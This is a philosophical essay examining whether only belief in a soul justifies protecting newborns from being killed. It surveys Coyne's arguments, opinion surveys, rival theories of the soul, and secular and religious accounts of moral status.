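# The Soul, Moral Status and Secular Accounts of Killing Infants

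## The claim that infants are protected only by belief in a soul

Infanticide is the intentional killing of an infant. Philosophers usually discuss the killing of newborns, often by their parents or with their parents' consent. Nearly every modern state punishes infanticide as a form of homicide, and most people, religious or not, condemn it. Philosophers agree much less about why it is wrong. A newborn cannot reason, plan or speak, and an adult dog surpasses it in most of the mental abilities people cite to explain what is special about human beings. Yet almost everyone thinks that killing the baby is far worse than killing the dog.

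Religious thinkers have long explained the special protection of infants by saying that human beings have souls, while animals have none or have souls of a lower kind. Secular philosophers have instead appealed to the infant's capacity for pain, the life ahead of it, its membership of the human species, or its ties with the people who care for it. Some critics think that all of these secular explanations fail. They see this protection as a leftover of religion, and think that people who stop believing in the soul have no good reason to keep protecting infants in this way.

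### Coyne's posts and the replies

The retired evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne gave a blunt version of that view on his blog in July 2017. Coyne (2017), *Should one be allowed to euthanize severely deformed or doomed newborns?*, argued that doctors should be free to end the lives of some gravely ill newborns by injection if the parents agree. He was following the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who had defended the practice of a Dutch hospital in Groningen, where doctors had done this in 22 cases over seven years. Coyne compared the injection with switching off such a baby's respirator, which doctors may already do, and with aborting a fetus that has the same condition, which is legal in many places. He also compared it with putting down pets to spare them a painful death. He thought people balk at the injection because they see humans as special, and that this comes from religion,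 in particular from the view that "humans, unlike animals, are endowed with a soul". He predicted that "when religion vanishes, as it will, so will much of the opposition".

Two weeks later, Coyne sharpened the claim in *More outraged Christian and right-wing venues attack the argument for euthanasia* (2017). He asked why a newborn human should differ from an adult horse, dog or chimpanzee, and answered, "There's no reason I can see unless you're religious". He was referring to the belief that only humans have souls.

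Coyne's practical proposal was narrower than this reasoning. *Now I am become Professor Death, the destroyer of infants* (2017), his reply to a lot of angry mail, limited euthanasia to infants who will soon die or who have no prospect of a worthwhile existence, and required the consent of both the parents and the attending doctors. Coyne said he did not have babies with Down's syndrome in mind. He would consider euthanasia for such a child only in an extreme case, with great suffering and nobody willing to give care.

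Wesley Smith, a bioethics writer who campaigns against euthanasia, replied in National Review that human exceptionalism, the view that human life has a unique value simply because it is human, "can include religious views, but it definitely does not require them". He pointed to disability rights activists, who are among the fiercest opponents of infanticide and by his account are mostly secular, politically liberal and not opposed to abortion. He also warned that universal human rights cannot survive the loss of human exceptionalism, because the powerful would then decide which people count. This is a reason to want human exceptionalism to be true, but Smith's short article gives no secular reason to think it is true.

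The British writer Kenan Malik had tried to give a secular argument against killing infants five years earlier. He was responding to the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva, who had argued in a medical ethics journal that killing a newborn, even a healthy one, should be permissible wherever abortion is. Malik's *Abortion, Infanticide, Humanity, Free Speech* attributes their conclusion to utilitarianism rather than atheism, and says most atheists would reject it. Malik argues that humans' capacity for rational dialogue makes possible a web of reciprocal rights and obligations, and that a baby joins this moral community at birth. It is hard to say whether this works, since a newborn cannot yet take part in dialogue. But the argument does not rely on God or a soul, and Coyne's posts do not consider it.

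In *More outrage from the Right and the religious about infant euthanasia* (2017), Coyne conceded that some human exceptionalism has no religious source, and that some of the opposition comes from disabled people who imagine themselves in the infant's place. But he kept his main point, arguing that although humans differ from other animals in knowing that they will die and in looking forward to the rest of their lives, newborns do neither.

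That concession shows that the dispute contains two claims. One is a causal claim about history and psychology, that people oppose infanticide because of religion. The other is a justifying claim, that only a soul would make their opposition rational. Either could be true without the other. Quakers and evangelical Christians led the British campaign against the slave trade, but it doesn't follow that an atheist has no reason to object to slavery. Conversely, opposition to infanticide could come entirely from parental instinct and still have no good argument behind it.

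The appeal to mercy in Coyne's posts does not depend on any claim about souls. Many people who think that a dying adult matters as much as anyone else accept that a doctor may end that adult's life on request. Someone could think the same of a suffering baby, though the baby, in a large difference, cannot ask. The claim about souls matters mainly for healthy newborns. If only a soul could set a baby above a dog, and there are no souls, then killing a healthy baby would in itself be no worse than killing a healthy dog. Coyne does not draw this conclusion. Singer has come closer to it in a passage that Malik quotes, where he writes that killing a newborn is "never equivalent to killing a person".

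### Does religion explain the opposition?

Some history supports the causal claim. Greek and Roman parents could expose an unwanted newborn, which meant leaving it outdoors to die or to be picked up by strangers, who often raised it as a slave. Aristotle proposed in the *Politics* that the law should forbid the rearing of deformed children. Jews stood out for refusing to expose infants. Philo of Alexandria, a Jewish philosopher of the first century, condemned the practice as murder, and the Roman historian Tacitus, who disliked the Jews, wrote that they thought it a crime to kill a newborn child. Early Christians adopted the prohibition. In 374, under Christian emperors, Roman law made killing an infant a capital crime.

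Belief in souls explains much less of the protection given to infants than religion does. Aristotle held that every living thing has a soul, though not the immortal soul of later Christian teaching, and he wanted deformed infants left to die. Some lawmakers restricted infanticide for reasons that had nothing to do with souls. The Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus describes a law, which he credits to Romulus, that required Romans to rear all their sons and their first-born daughters. He presents it as a way to fill the new city with people. The law let parents expose a badly deformed baby once five neighbours had seen it. In 1950 the People's Republic of China, an officially atheist state, banned the drowning of newborns in its marriage law.

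Survey evidence is similarly mixed. The most direct comes from Austria, where *Determinants of Public Attitudes towards Euthanasia in Adults and Physician-Assisted Death* (Stolz, Burkert and colleagues, 2015) reported interviews with 1,971 people. One question asked whether a doctor should be allowed to end the life of a severely disabled or ill newborn. About a quarter of respondents gave no clear answer, and 69% of the rest were against. For each step down a four-point scale from strongly religious to not religious at all, the odds of rejection fell by about a third. But Austrians who belonged to no church rejected ending the newborn's life about as often as Catholics did, even though they were clearly more open to euthanasia for adults, which is awkward for Coyne's prediction.

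The same survey found a second predictor, authoritarianism, that fits his account badly. The least authoritarian people, meaning those least inclined to conform and least hostile to people who deviate from the norm, were the most likely to reject the newborn's death.

Religion is one of several factors associated with medical staff's views on euthanasia law. *Should euthanasia be legal?*, by Cuttini, Casotto and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,391 doctors and 3,410 nurses in neonatal intensive care units across ten European countries. Religious staff were less likely to want the law relaxed, as were staff with children. Views also differed widely by country: 53% of doctors in the Netherlands wanted the law to allow more active euthanasia, against 24% in France. Staff in Sweden, one of the least religious countries in Europe, were among those who found the practice less acceptable, along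 with staff in Italy and Spain.

Two smaller studies suggest what else shapes these judgments. Deak and Saroglou (2017), in *Terminating a Child's Life?*, surveyed 213 people, mostly students, soon after Belgium had extended legal euthanasia to minors who can understand the decision. Religious respondents disapproved more, but empathy and generosity predicted disapproval separately. The law does not cover newborns, so the study bears on them only by analogy. In Britain, Brick, Kahane and colleagues (2019), in *Worth living or worth dying?*, asked 130 people, 59% of them without a religion, when doctors should stop life support for an infant. Participants rated religion the least important consideration and pain the most important. Even so, 75% thought that doctors must keep treating a severely disabled baby who could form very basic relationships, while fewer than 5% said the same of a baby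 with no awareness. If souls exist, presumably both babies have one, so belief in souls cannot explain why participants judged the two cases differently.

Larger polls on related questions show that religion has some effect, but its size varies. *Public Attitudes Toward Ethics and Practices in End-of-Life Decision-Making for Neonates* (Schneider, Roll and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 2,116 Germans, found that 16.7% of church members disapproved of euthanasia, compared with 7.5% of others. Opinions about newborns in particular varied little with background. *Views on Medical Treatment Decisions by Proxy* (Liu, 2013) covered whether parents may refuse treatment for a baby with a life-threatening defect, and found that 57% of US adults wanted as much treatment as possible. This view was held by 81% of Hispanic Catholics and 41% of white mainline Protestants, although both groups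 belong to churches that teach that human beings have souls.

All of these surveys measured religiosity or affiliation, which is a poor measure of belief in a soul. A believer may oppose infanticide because they think only God may end a life, which Deak and Saroglou take to be the basic religious objection to euthanasia. The religious critics whose messages Coyne printed on 28 July and 1 August invoke Christ's authority, a curse in Deuteronomy and the sin of playing God, but none mentions the infant's soul. Evangelical Times' *Euthanasia for disabled babies?*, another reply to Coyne, appeals to the biblical teaching that God made humans in his image. So the causal claim holds in a weak form. Religion helped to spread the prohibition and still strengthens it, but many non-religious people share it, and belief in a soul in particular seems to play a modest part.

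### The terms of the argument

The justifying claim needs more careful language, because the words in it have both everyday and technical uses.

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it and not merely damage it. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whereas kicking a parked car damages the car and wrongs its owner. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, cite the philosopher David DeGrazia's definition, under which a being has moral status if moral agents have obligations regarding it, it has interests, and the obligations rest at least partly on those interests. The duty not to kick the car doesn't give the car moral status because the duty rests on the owner's interests.

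A being has an interest in whatever would make its life go better or worse, even if it doesn't want the thing or know about it. A baby with an ear infection, for example, has an interest in antibiotics.

Full moral status, which people ordinarily credit to adult humans, includes the strongest protection against killing. Surgeons may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs, but many people see nothing wrong with killing a pig for its heart valves. Most of those people would still say it is wrong to torment the pig, so they credit it with some moral status, but less than full.

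The word "person" causes the most confusion. In the psychological sense that Singer uses, a person is a being that is aware of itself as existing over time. A woman who dreads an operation next month is a person in this sense, and a newborn almost certainly is not. But Clarke and Savulescu point out that many philosophers use the word for any being with full moral status, and that infants usually count as persons on that usage. "Infants are not persons" can therefore be a fairly safe claim about infant psychology or a highly contested moral claim, and the moral claim needs further argument even if the psychological one is true.

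The word "infanticide" describes an act without judging it. It applies both to a Roman father who left a healthy daughter on a rubbish heap and to a Dutch doctor who, at the parents' request, gives a lethal injection to a baby in unbearable pain.

### The justifying claim in four steps

With these terms in place, Coyne's remark about the horse, the dog and the chimpanzee unpacks into an argument about what would have to be true for a soul, and only a soul, to protect a newborn:

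1. Souls exist.
2. Newborn humans have them, and dogs and horses do not have souls of the same kind.
3. Having such a soul gives a being full moral status.
4. Nothing else about a newborn gives it full moral status.

A believer who thinks infants are protected because they have souls has to defend the claims that souls exist, that newborns have them and that they matter morally. The believer can stay neutral about whether anything else would also protect infants. Coyne, by contrast, denies that souls exist, so his conclusion depends on the fourth step, that nothing else could protect infants.

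This claim rules out every secular account of why infants should be protected, so a single sound one would refute it. Coyne defends the claim only briefly. He looks for a mental ability that newborns have and other animals lack, considers awareness of death, a sense of the future, rationality and sentience, and finds none. This is a good argument against accounts that base full moral status on what a being can do now. It does not apply to accounts that appeal to the future the baby stands to lose, the kind of being it is or the relationships it belongs to. The comparison with animals also does not have to lower the baby's status. As Clarke and Savulescu note, we could instead raise the status of animals whose minds match an infant's, although many people will not accept what that would demand of them.

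The third step deserves as much suspicion, though both sides tend to grant it without argument. Even if every newborn has a soul, we would still need to explain why having an immaterial part makes it wrong to kill a baby who feels, knows and wants exactly what it would on the atheist's account. If there is no explanation, infants lose nothing when people stop believing in souls, and believers and atheists alike need some other reason to protect them.

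## What a soul is supposed to be, and which beings would have one

Anyone who thinks that souls protect infants must hold that newborn babies have a kind of soul that dogs and horses lack, or have only in some lesser form. Whether there could be such a soul depends on what a soul is. In *The Ethics of Killing*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2002) distinguishes three conceptions: something that is neither mind nor body, the form that organises a living body, and the thing in us that thinks and feels. McMahan was asking when each of us begins to exist, and he rejects all three. But his arguments also bear on which creatures would have souls, and some of the answers would surprise believers.

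### A soul that is neither mind nor body

McMahan suspects that most people believe both that we are souls and that we begin to exist at conception. A newly fertilised egg is a single cell with no nervous system, so he asks what its soul could be like.

The soul might already be conscious before the brain develops, in which case each of us spent months unable to sense or express anything and later forgot it. Nobody has any evidence of this. Or the soul might have the capacity for consciousness while something holds it back, but it is hard to see what could hold back a thing that isn't physical. If the soul needs a brain to be conscious, then consciousness seems to depend on the brain, and we should expect it to stop when the brain dies.

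The remaining option is a soul with no capacity for consciousness at conception. This fits the facts best, but it leaves very little to believe in. Such a soul is not the mind, since it exists without one, and it is not the body, since believers expect it to outlive the body. McMahan calls it featureless and finds it hard to imagine what would count as evidence that it exists.

A featureless soul is compatible with any history. John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that if having the same soul is all it takes to be the same man, then Socrates, Pilate and Cesare Borgia may have been one man, because nothing in the nature of matter stops a single spirit from joining several bodies in turn. Equally, a woman who seems to live one continuous life might get a new soul every week, each taking over the memories of the last. And a soul that survives death but stays unconscious for ever is hard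 to distinguish from one that no longer exists.

McMahan is discussing conception here, but his point also applies to birth. If souls arrived with the first breath, or at the age of seven, or if one baby in three never received one, babies would look and behave as they do now. So would dogs if they all had souls. A believer can accept on the authority of scripture or a church that babies have featureless souls and dogs do not, but nothing anyone could learn about babies or dogs would be evidence for or against that belief.

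### The soul as the form of a living body

Aristotle had a much more definite idea, which Thomas Aquinas adopted in the thirteenth century and Catholic thinkers still defend. A lump of bronze is a statue only if it has a certain shape. In the same way, flesh and bone make up a living thing only if they are organised in a certain way, and the soul is that organisation. Philosophers call the theory hylomorphism, from the Greek words for matter and form. On this view each of us is a body organised in a human way, not a soul. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom McMahan quotes, called this "a polite form of materialism".

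Evidence for a soul of this kind is easy to find, because the evidence is what a living thing can do. Aquinas followed Aristotle in sorting souls by their powers. Plants feed and grow, so they have nutritive souls. Animals also perceive, so they have sensitive souls. Human beings also reason, so they have rational or intellectual souls. A dog therefore has a soul of a lower grade than a human being's, which is the sort of difference a defender of infants is looking for.

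But newborns don't reason, and McMahan distinguishes having a capacity from having the potential to develop it. A newborn has the potential for sexual reproduction but not the capacity, because its reproductive organs are immature. He argues that if the soul is the way a body is organised, it must be the way the body is organised now, not later. Reasoning requires a highly developed cerebral cortex. If rationality means a level of thought that sets us apart from other animals, babies lack the capacity for it until at least some months after birth. So a strict hylomorphist should say that a newborn has an animal's soul.

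McMahan treats this as a refutation, since hardly anyone believes that he or she came into existence months after being born. Haldane and Lee (2003) report in *Aquinas on Human Ensoulment, Abortion and the Value of Life* that Thomas Fienus, a Louvain professor of medicine who died in 1631, raised a starker form of the same worry. Fienus argued that if the rational soul arrived only with the higher mental functions, it would arrive two or three years after birth, and he concluded that it must be there from conception. Someone less sure about infants could instead accept the late arrival, and would then have an argument from the nature of the soul for classing newborns with dogs.

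McMahan's version of the theory suits Aristotle better than Aquinas, though. McMahan says that a hylomorphic soul can no more leave its body than a shape can leave its bronze, but Aquinas thought the rational soul could exist without the body. In *Whether the intellectual soul is produced from the semen?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that the body plays no part in the act of understanding, so the soul that understands must be able to exist by itself. He concludes that no physical process could produce such a soul and that God has to create it. In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, he explains that plant and animal souls do nothing without the body and so come into being through ordinary bodily generation.

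This gives Thomists, the followers of Aquinas, some room to reply. If the rational soul is an immaterial thing with a power of its own, a baby could have it before the power shows. McMahan answers that such a soul is no longer a form of the body and has become the nonphysical thinker that Descartes believed in, with all the difficulties that brings.

### The soul as the thing that thinks

René Descartes thought that matter could not think or feel, and many people still find it hard to see how it could. He concluded that a nonphysical substance, the soul, does our thinking and feeling. On this view, the soul and the body act on each other, but the soul could exist without any body. Most people who believe in ghosts or in heaven probably have something like this in mind.

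Descartes held that the soul is always thinking, even in the womb, and that we forget those early thoughts. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne defends a more plausible version, in which the essence of the soul is a capacity for experience and action. On this view, a soul can survive dreamless sleep without doing anything.

A Cartesian soul, unlike the featureless soul, would be the thing that is conscious, so evidence of consciousness would be evidence of a soul. McMahan thinks a Cartesian should therefore date the soul's arrival from the first signs of consciousness in the fetus. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at an American university, reports that most scientists seem to place the start of consciousness in the middle or late second trimester, while some suggest it could be as early as twelve weeks. Swinburne thought the soul starts to function at about twenty weeks. If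 any of these dates is right, a healthy newborn has a Cartesian soul.

Goetz, in *Soul-Body Dualism and Science*, says that we don't need a theory to know whether we have souls or only conscious brains, because we seem to be directly aware of ourselves as single things without parts, which a brain is not. Johnson, in *Do souls exist?*, replies that looking inward shows at most that we have minds, not that the mind is a substance that could continue to exist without a brain. Johnson seems right. Looking inward also shows each of us only our own case, so it could not show anyone whether a newborn has a soul.

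A subtler argument starts from the fact that brains have fuzzy edges. If a brain can think, it is hard to say why the same brain minus one surface atom cannot, and any skull contains countless such objects. The philosopher Peter Unger, who gave up materialism over this puzzle, concluded that there is one thinker because there is one soul that works with all of them. Hershenov and Taylor, in *Split Brains*, also find the argument persuasive. Materialists have other answers. David Lewis, for instance, thought that things which overlap almost completely count as one for ordinary purposes. Even if Unger is right, the same reasoning would give a dog a soul, since its brain has fuzzy edges too.

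### When the soul arrives

Aquinas thought that a human embryo has a succession of souls, each of which replaces the one before and takes over its work. The embryo has a nutritive soul from the beginning, then a sensitive soul, and finally a rational soul, which God creates. According to McMahan, Aquinas thought the rational soul arrives forty days after conception in males and ninety in females. Aquinas was relying on Aristotle, who wrongly believed that male fetuses start moving at forty days and female fetuses at ninety.

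Movement remained important for centuries. English speakers called the first movements a pregnant woman could feel "quickening", from the old sense of "quick" as "alive", and took them as a sign that the soul had come. McMahan says this is why Americans generally accepted first-trimester abortion before the middle of the nineteenth century. The Catholic Church condemned abortion at every stage but treated early abortions as a lesser sin. Haldane and Lee describe advice from Silvester Prieras, a Dominican writing in the early sixteenth century, for cases where nobody could tell whether the fetus had already received its soul. He said the penitent should confess to the greater sin and receive the punishment for the lesser one.

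All of these dates fall before birth. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that a fetus has no rational soul until it is born. The ancient Stoics thought that a child received its soul at birth, through contact with the outside air, and became rational only at fourteen.

Haldane and Lee attribute the Church's later move towards conception mainly to advances in embryology. In the medieval theory, semen gradually solidified menstrual fluid into a body, so for some weeks there was nothing with a human form for a human soul to organise. Scientists rejected this theory once they understood the egg and fertilisation. In 1869 Pope Pius IX dropped the distinction between early and late abortions from the rules on excommunication. In 1886 John Gaynor, a doctor in New Brunswick, argued in *At What Moment Does the Rational Soul Enter the Body?* that it enters at conception, because "where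 life is, a soul is". Aquinas would have agreed that a living embryo has a soul, since he thought even plants have souls. He doubted only that the embryo's first soul was a human one.

Aquinas's readers still argue about what he should have said had he known modern biology. Robert Pasnau's *Souls and the Beginning of Life (A Reply to Haldane and Lee)* (2003) uses Aquinas's metaphysics to argue that abortion is always a grave loss but becomes murder only after about the middle of the second trimester. In *Rational Souls and the Beginning of Life (A Reply to Robert Pasnau)* (2003), Haldane and Lee answer that a body is ready for a human soul as soon as it has enough organisation for full human development, which they think an embryo has from conception. They also accuse Pasnau of confusing a passive potentiality with an active capacity. A block of marble can become a statue if a sculptor works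 on it, whereas an embryo with food and shelter builds its own brain.

Followers of Descartes have had a similar argument. The philosopher Kenneth Himma, who believes in an immaterial soul, argued that a soul belongs to a body only if the two affect each other, and that a fetus therefore cannot be a person before its brain has electrical activity. Francis Beckwith, in *Of souls, selves, and cerebrums*, replied that Himma looked for the soul only in mental activity. Beckwith follows Aquinas in believing that the soul also directs the body's growth and keeps it the same individual through every change.

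Beckwith gives the example of a German Shepherd puppy that dies before it ever barks. The puppy was still the kind of animal that barks, so never barking was a lack, whereas a frog that cannot bark lacks nothing. Beckwith says that a human being who cannot reason, because of age or disability, is in the puppy's position.

This is the best answer defenders of the soul have to the objection that a rational soul would arrive months after birth. It also lets them distinguish babies from dogs, as they want to, since a baby's growth leads towards reasoning and a dog's does not. But it leaves the way human beings grow as the only evidence for the soul. McMahan points out that if a rational soul is present before the brain even begins to form, its essence must be whatever biological factor distinguishes human organisms from other animals. An atheist can accept all of that biology, and some secular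 philosophers base a baby's protection on the kind of being it is, without mentioning a soul.

Identical twins raise a separate difficulty for ensoulment at conception. In roughly the first two weeks, an embryo can split into two, and each half can become a baby. *Moral uncertainty in bioethical argumentation* sets out two options for philosophers who think that a human being begins in a single event. Either the original human being ended and two new ones began, or the original survived and a second appeared beside it. McMahan thinks both are hard to believe of souls. If the original soul ended, every pair of identical twins began with a death that nobody mourns. If it went with one twin, the other either got a new soul from somewhere or has none. God might have foreseen the split and put two souls into the fertilised egg, but McMahan sees no evidence that a fertilised egg contains even one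 conscious being.

Some Thomists answer that no single human being existed yet. Norman Ford, an Australian priest, argued that each cell of the early embryo is a separate organism with its own internal clock, synchronized with the others. *A Thomistic Perspective on the Beginning of Personhood*, a 2007 article by Jason Eberl, gives the theologian Germain Grisez's reply that synchronized cells are just what we should expect from the parts of one developing individual. Beckwith leaves the question open, allowing that a whole human being may not exist until the primitive streak, the first trace of the body's axis, appears at about fourteen days. A newborn can no longer split into twins, so the puzzle about twins gives no reason to doubt that newborns have souls.

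### Damaged and divided brains

The strongest evidence against Cartesian souls is that changes to the brain can change how a person thinks and behaves. In September 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman, and destroyed part of the front of his brain. People who had known him as responsible and considerate now found him rude, careless and unable to keep to a plan. Johnson concedes that some writers doubt how much Gage changed. But neuroscientists have since linked language, vision, emotion and decision-making to particular regions of the brain, often by studying patients who lost one ability after an injury to one place. If the soul does our thinking without needing a brain, it is hard to explain why a stroke can take away speech or why a few drinks affect judgement.

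A defender of the soul might say that the abilities survive in the soul and that a damaged brain only stops the soul from showing them. Johnson finds this absurd. We would have to believe that Gage was still a gentle man who swore at people whenever he tried to be kind. We would also have to believe that someone with Alzheimer's disease remembers her children perfectly well while her brain makes her ask who they are.

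Few philosophers who believe in souls now defend this idea. Hershenov and Taylor quote Dean Zimmerman, a dualist (someone who believes that mind and body are distinct), as saying that all contemporary dualist philosophers accept that thinking depends on a working brain. Swinburne compares the soul to a light bulb, which gives no light without a socket. Goetz cites C. Stephen Evans, who observes that people hardly needed neuroscience to learn that a blow to the head can stop someone thinking. Finding out which part of the brain does what adds detail to what dualists already knew.

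Evidence that the mind depends on the brain doesn't prove that the mind is the brain, so these replies are fair. But Johnson compares the soul to caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought flowed into things and made them hot. (He calls it phlogiston, but that was the substance chemists thought escaped from things as they burned.) Once scientists had explained heat by the motion of particles, a believer could still say that caloric made the particles move, but caloric no longer explained anything. If the dualist reply is right, a living baby's soul can think and feel no more than its brain allows, so the baby's mental life is the same whether or not it has a soul.

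Surgeons have treated some patients with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, so that a seizure could not spread from one side to the other. Researchers, among them the Nobel laureate Roger Sperry, then presented something different to each hemisphere. Each hemisphere could respond through the parts of the body that it alone controlled, and each showed awareness of things that the other was unaware of. The patients seemed to have two streams of consciousness at once.

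McMahan thinks that a Cartesian soul cannot have two separate streams of consciousness. If the soul is whatever is conscious, it extends exactly as far as its consciousness does, and an experience that it isn't conscious of must belong to another soul. He considers several explanations of surgery that seems to divide a patient's consciousness between the two hemispheres, and finds none of them credible. The operation might destroy one soul and create two, which would make it something like murder. The old soul might stay with one hemisphere, while the other either acquires a new soul or only seems to be conscious. Or every brain might contain two souls that normally operate in sync.

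He also adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman's two brain hemispheres are so alike that each can support her whole mental life. After an accident, surgeons transplant one into each of her two identical sisters, whose own hemispheres have been destroyed. Two people wake up, each sure that she is the original woman. If the woman was a single soul, a believer in souls has to explain where the second soul came from.

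Hershenov and Taylor think the argument from split brains wrongly assumes that all the thoughts in a soul must be accessible to one another. A woman who cannot recall a name today but remembers it tomorrow has the same soul on both days, although part of its contents was inaccessible on the first. They see no reason why a soul could not also be cut off from some of its thoughts at a single moment.

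Their explanation relies on the idea that thought depends on the brain. Suppose that brain state A gives the soul one thought and brain state B gives it another. To think the two together, the soul needs a third brain state, C, which occurs only if A and B interact. If a surgeon cuts the connection between A and B, C never occurs, so the soul still has both thoughts but cannot compare them. Hershenov and Taylor add that split-brain patients seldom behave like two people fighting over one body. For the sisters they prefer a different account, in which God creates one new soul, because after the transplants there would clearly be two separate people.

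This is a good answer to the objection that one soul with two streams makes no sense, but it leaves the soul little to do except be the subject that has the thoughts. The soul cannot have a thought that the brain doesn't supply or connect two thoughts that the brain keeps apart, and it counts as one soul partly because it goes with one brain. In practice, anyone trying to find out whether a newborn had such a soul would have to look for a working brain.

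### Which animals have souls

If the soul is whatever feels and perceives, then every animal that feels and perceives has one, and McMahan gives the cockroach as an example. Descartes avoided this result by denying that animals are conscious. Some of his followers, who regarded animals as machines, cut them up alive and admired how well they imitated pain. No one can seriously hold that view now. As McMahan says, the evidence that a dog feels pain is much the same as the evidence that another person does, namely behaviour and a nervous system. The only evidence missing in the dog's case is language, which babies also lack.

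A dualist could say instead that simple feelings need no soul and only higher kinds of thought do. McMahan replies that we would then have no reason to think infants have souls, because their mental lives are no more sophisticated than those of some animals. The central difficulty for anyone who wants a Cartesian soul to separate babies from dogs is that feeling would be evidence of a soul in both, while requiring reasoning or self-awareness would leave no evidence of one in newborns.

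Some dualists accept that animals have souls. William Hasker, who thinks that brains generate souls by a natural process, teases those who think God creates each one. They must, he says, picture God making billions of souls for spiders, mosquitoes and intestinal parasites, and then explain what becomes of them all. Goetz answers that Hasker's theory produces just as many souls, since Hasker believes that when a hydra, a tiny freshwater animal, regrows from pieces, each new animal has a new soul. Goetz has a point, and the number of souls is no objection to believing in them. But a soul that mosquitoes also have cannot explain why babies deserve special protection.

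Perhaps human souls are better than animal souls. Hershenov and Taylor say that newborns are conscious but not self-conscious, and that the same soul will use its further powers later. A dualist could add that a cat's soul has no such powers. Unger, however, thinks that all souls are equally rich, and that a human being thinks better than a cat only because of a better brain, as if the human had "a grand piano" and the cat a "darned kazoo". On his view, a newborn's soul would be no richer than a cat's.

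No observation could settle this disagreement. On both views the soul does only what its brain allows, so the baby and the cat would behave the same way whichever view was true. The baby's later progress in talking and reasoning doesn't settle it either, because the growth of its brain would explain that progress on Unger's view as well. A dualist who believes that babies have the superior soul must therefore rely on scripture or the teaching of a church, just like someone who believes in featureless souls.

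## Whether having a soul would give a newborn moral status

Suppose that every newborn baby has a soul and that no dog or horse has one like it. That would make killing the baby worse than killing the dog only if having such a soul affects how others should treat the being that has it. Philosophers who have tried to explain why it would, including several Christians, have found this hard.

### Moreland and Rae's case

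The philosopher J. P. Moreland and the ethicist Scott Rae, both of Biola University in California, argued at length in *Body and Soul* (2000) that the soul does matter to moral status. They defend a form of Aquinas's view and hold that the soul is an immaterial substance. They note that medicine began to raise hard questions about abortion, cloning and euthanasia just as many intellectuals, including Christians, stopped believing in souls, and they think this is no coincidence. Moreland still holds a similar view. In an interview reported by Mind Matters (2025), he argued that belief in universal human dignity requires a shared human nature.

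Kevin Corcoran, a Christian philosopher who thinks that human beings are wholly physical, tried to work out what the argument in the book was. Corcoran (2003), in *Material Persons, Immaterial Souls and an Ethic of Life*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. People who deny the soul think that being a person depends on having certain psychological properties, or the capacity for them.
2. If they are right, some living human organisms are not persons.
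3. An organism that is not a person lacks the moral status that would oblige us to protect its life.
4. So people who deny the soul must accept that we have no such obligation to some human organisms.

Corcoran was writing about fetuses and patients in a persistent vegetative state, but the argument covers newborns too if being a person requires the mental life of an older child or an adult. He accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but objects that the book gives no reason to believe the third premise. Dogs are not persons, he says, but it doesn't follow that we have no obligations in how we treat them.

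The third premise is trivially true if "person" just means a being with full moral status. But then someone who denies the soul has no reason to accept the first premise, since he may think full moral status depends on something other than psychology.

Corcoran also gives two reasons, neither involving a soul, for protecting a human being that is not yet a person. One is that it is wrong to destroy a being that will become a person. The other is that even a fetus with no prospect of becoming a person is a member of the human community, and killing a member weakens the bonds that keep the community healthy. Both reasons apply at least as well to a newborn, so people can oppose infanticide without believing in souls.

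Having a soul is not sufficient either. "Babies have immaterial souls" is a claim about what babies are made of, and it doesn't follow that we must not kill babies unless we add a moral principle, such as that it is wrong to kill anything with a soul. Corcoran admits this is the familiar point that an "ought" does not follow from an "is". He also claims that once everyone may add moral principles, a materialist can have an ethic that protects human life as firmly as a dualist's. Earl Conee defends a similar view of the abortion debate in *Metaphysics and the Morality of Abortion*. He studies four attempts to draw moral conclusions from theories about what persons are, and argues that the theory makes no moral difference in any of them.

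Ganssle (2005), in *Metaphysics, Ethics and Personhood*, gives the best reply to Corcoran. He agrees that a theory of persons settles nothing by itself, but says the same is true of moral principles. "Pay your debts" does not require me to give you ten dollars unless I borrowed ten dollars from you. Similarly, anyone who wants to ban fur farming on the ground that it is wrong to torture innocent persons has to show that minks are persons, and the argument would then depend mostly on the theory of persons.

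Ganssle also thinks that obligations come in degrees, which matters for infants. It is easy to find some reason to protect a fetus, a dog or a city park, but when that reason conflicts with another obligation, the weaker one gives way. He reads Moreland and Rae as claiming that people who deny souls can have a reason to protect a fetus, but that their protection will fail sooner.

Ganssle seems right about this. It is not clear that Corcoran's appeals to the baby's prospects and to community bonds would forbid surgeons to kill a newborn and use its organs to save five other patients. Corcoran has shown that an atheist can have a reason not to kill babies, but not that it is as strong as the reason not to kill adults. Dualists, though, also need to explain why having a soul should give a baby protection that strong.

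### Why a soul would matter

The philosopher R. G. Frey once wrote that one of "the best defenses" of the claim that all human beings have moral rights rests on immortal souls. He thought that without this argument, neither babies nor people with severe mental disabilities have rights. The argument gives rights to both but not to dogs, which its defenders do not believe have immortal souls. Few philosophers have come closer to saying that infants are protected only by belief in the soul. But Frey praises the argument for separating humans from other animals, which does not show that having a soul would give a baby moral status. Having grandparents who could talk also separates babies from dogs, and nobody thinks that this is why we may not kill babies. Frey later called the argument "traditional" instead of "best".

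Sencerz (2022), in *Moral Status of Animals*, quotes Frey and sets out four conditions for any argument that bases moral status on the soul. First, its defender must hold that every human being and no animal has an immortal soul. Second, the defender must keep immortality separate from ordinary mental abilities. Some animals surpass some humans in any such ability, so if these abilities brought immortality, some animals would have immortal souls or some humans would lack them. Third, the defender must explain how the soul relates to the mind and the body. Fourth, the defender must explain why immortality matters morally, and how much. Sencerz grants the first three conditions for the sake of argument and says that nobody has met the fourth.

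Sencerz tests the idea on an imaginary planet whose inhabitants, the namuhs, are exactly like human beings in body and mind but have no immortal souls. If only beings with immortal souls had moral status, it would not be wrong to farm namuhs for meat or torture them for fun. Sencerz finds this repugnant, as nearly everyone would. The namuhs eat tnalps, which are exactly like our plants but have immortal souls. Tnalps have no feelings or desires, and Sencerz sees no reason for the namuhs to eat each other instead.

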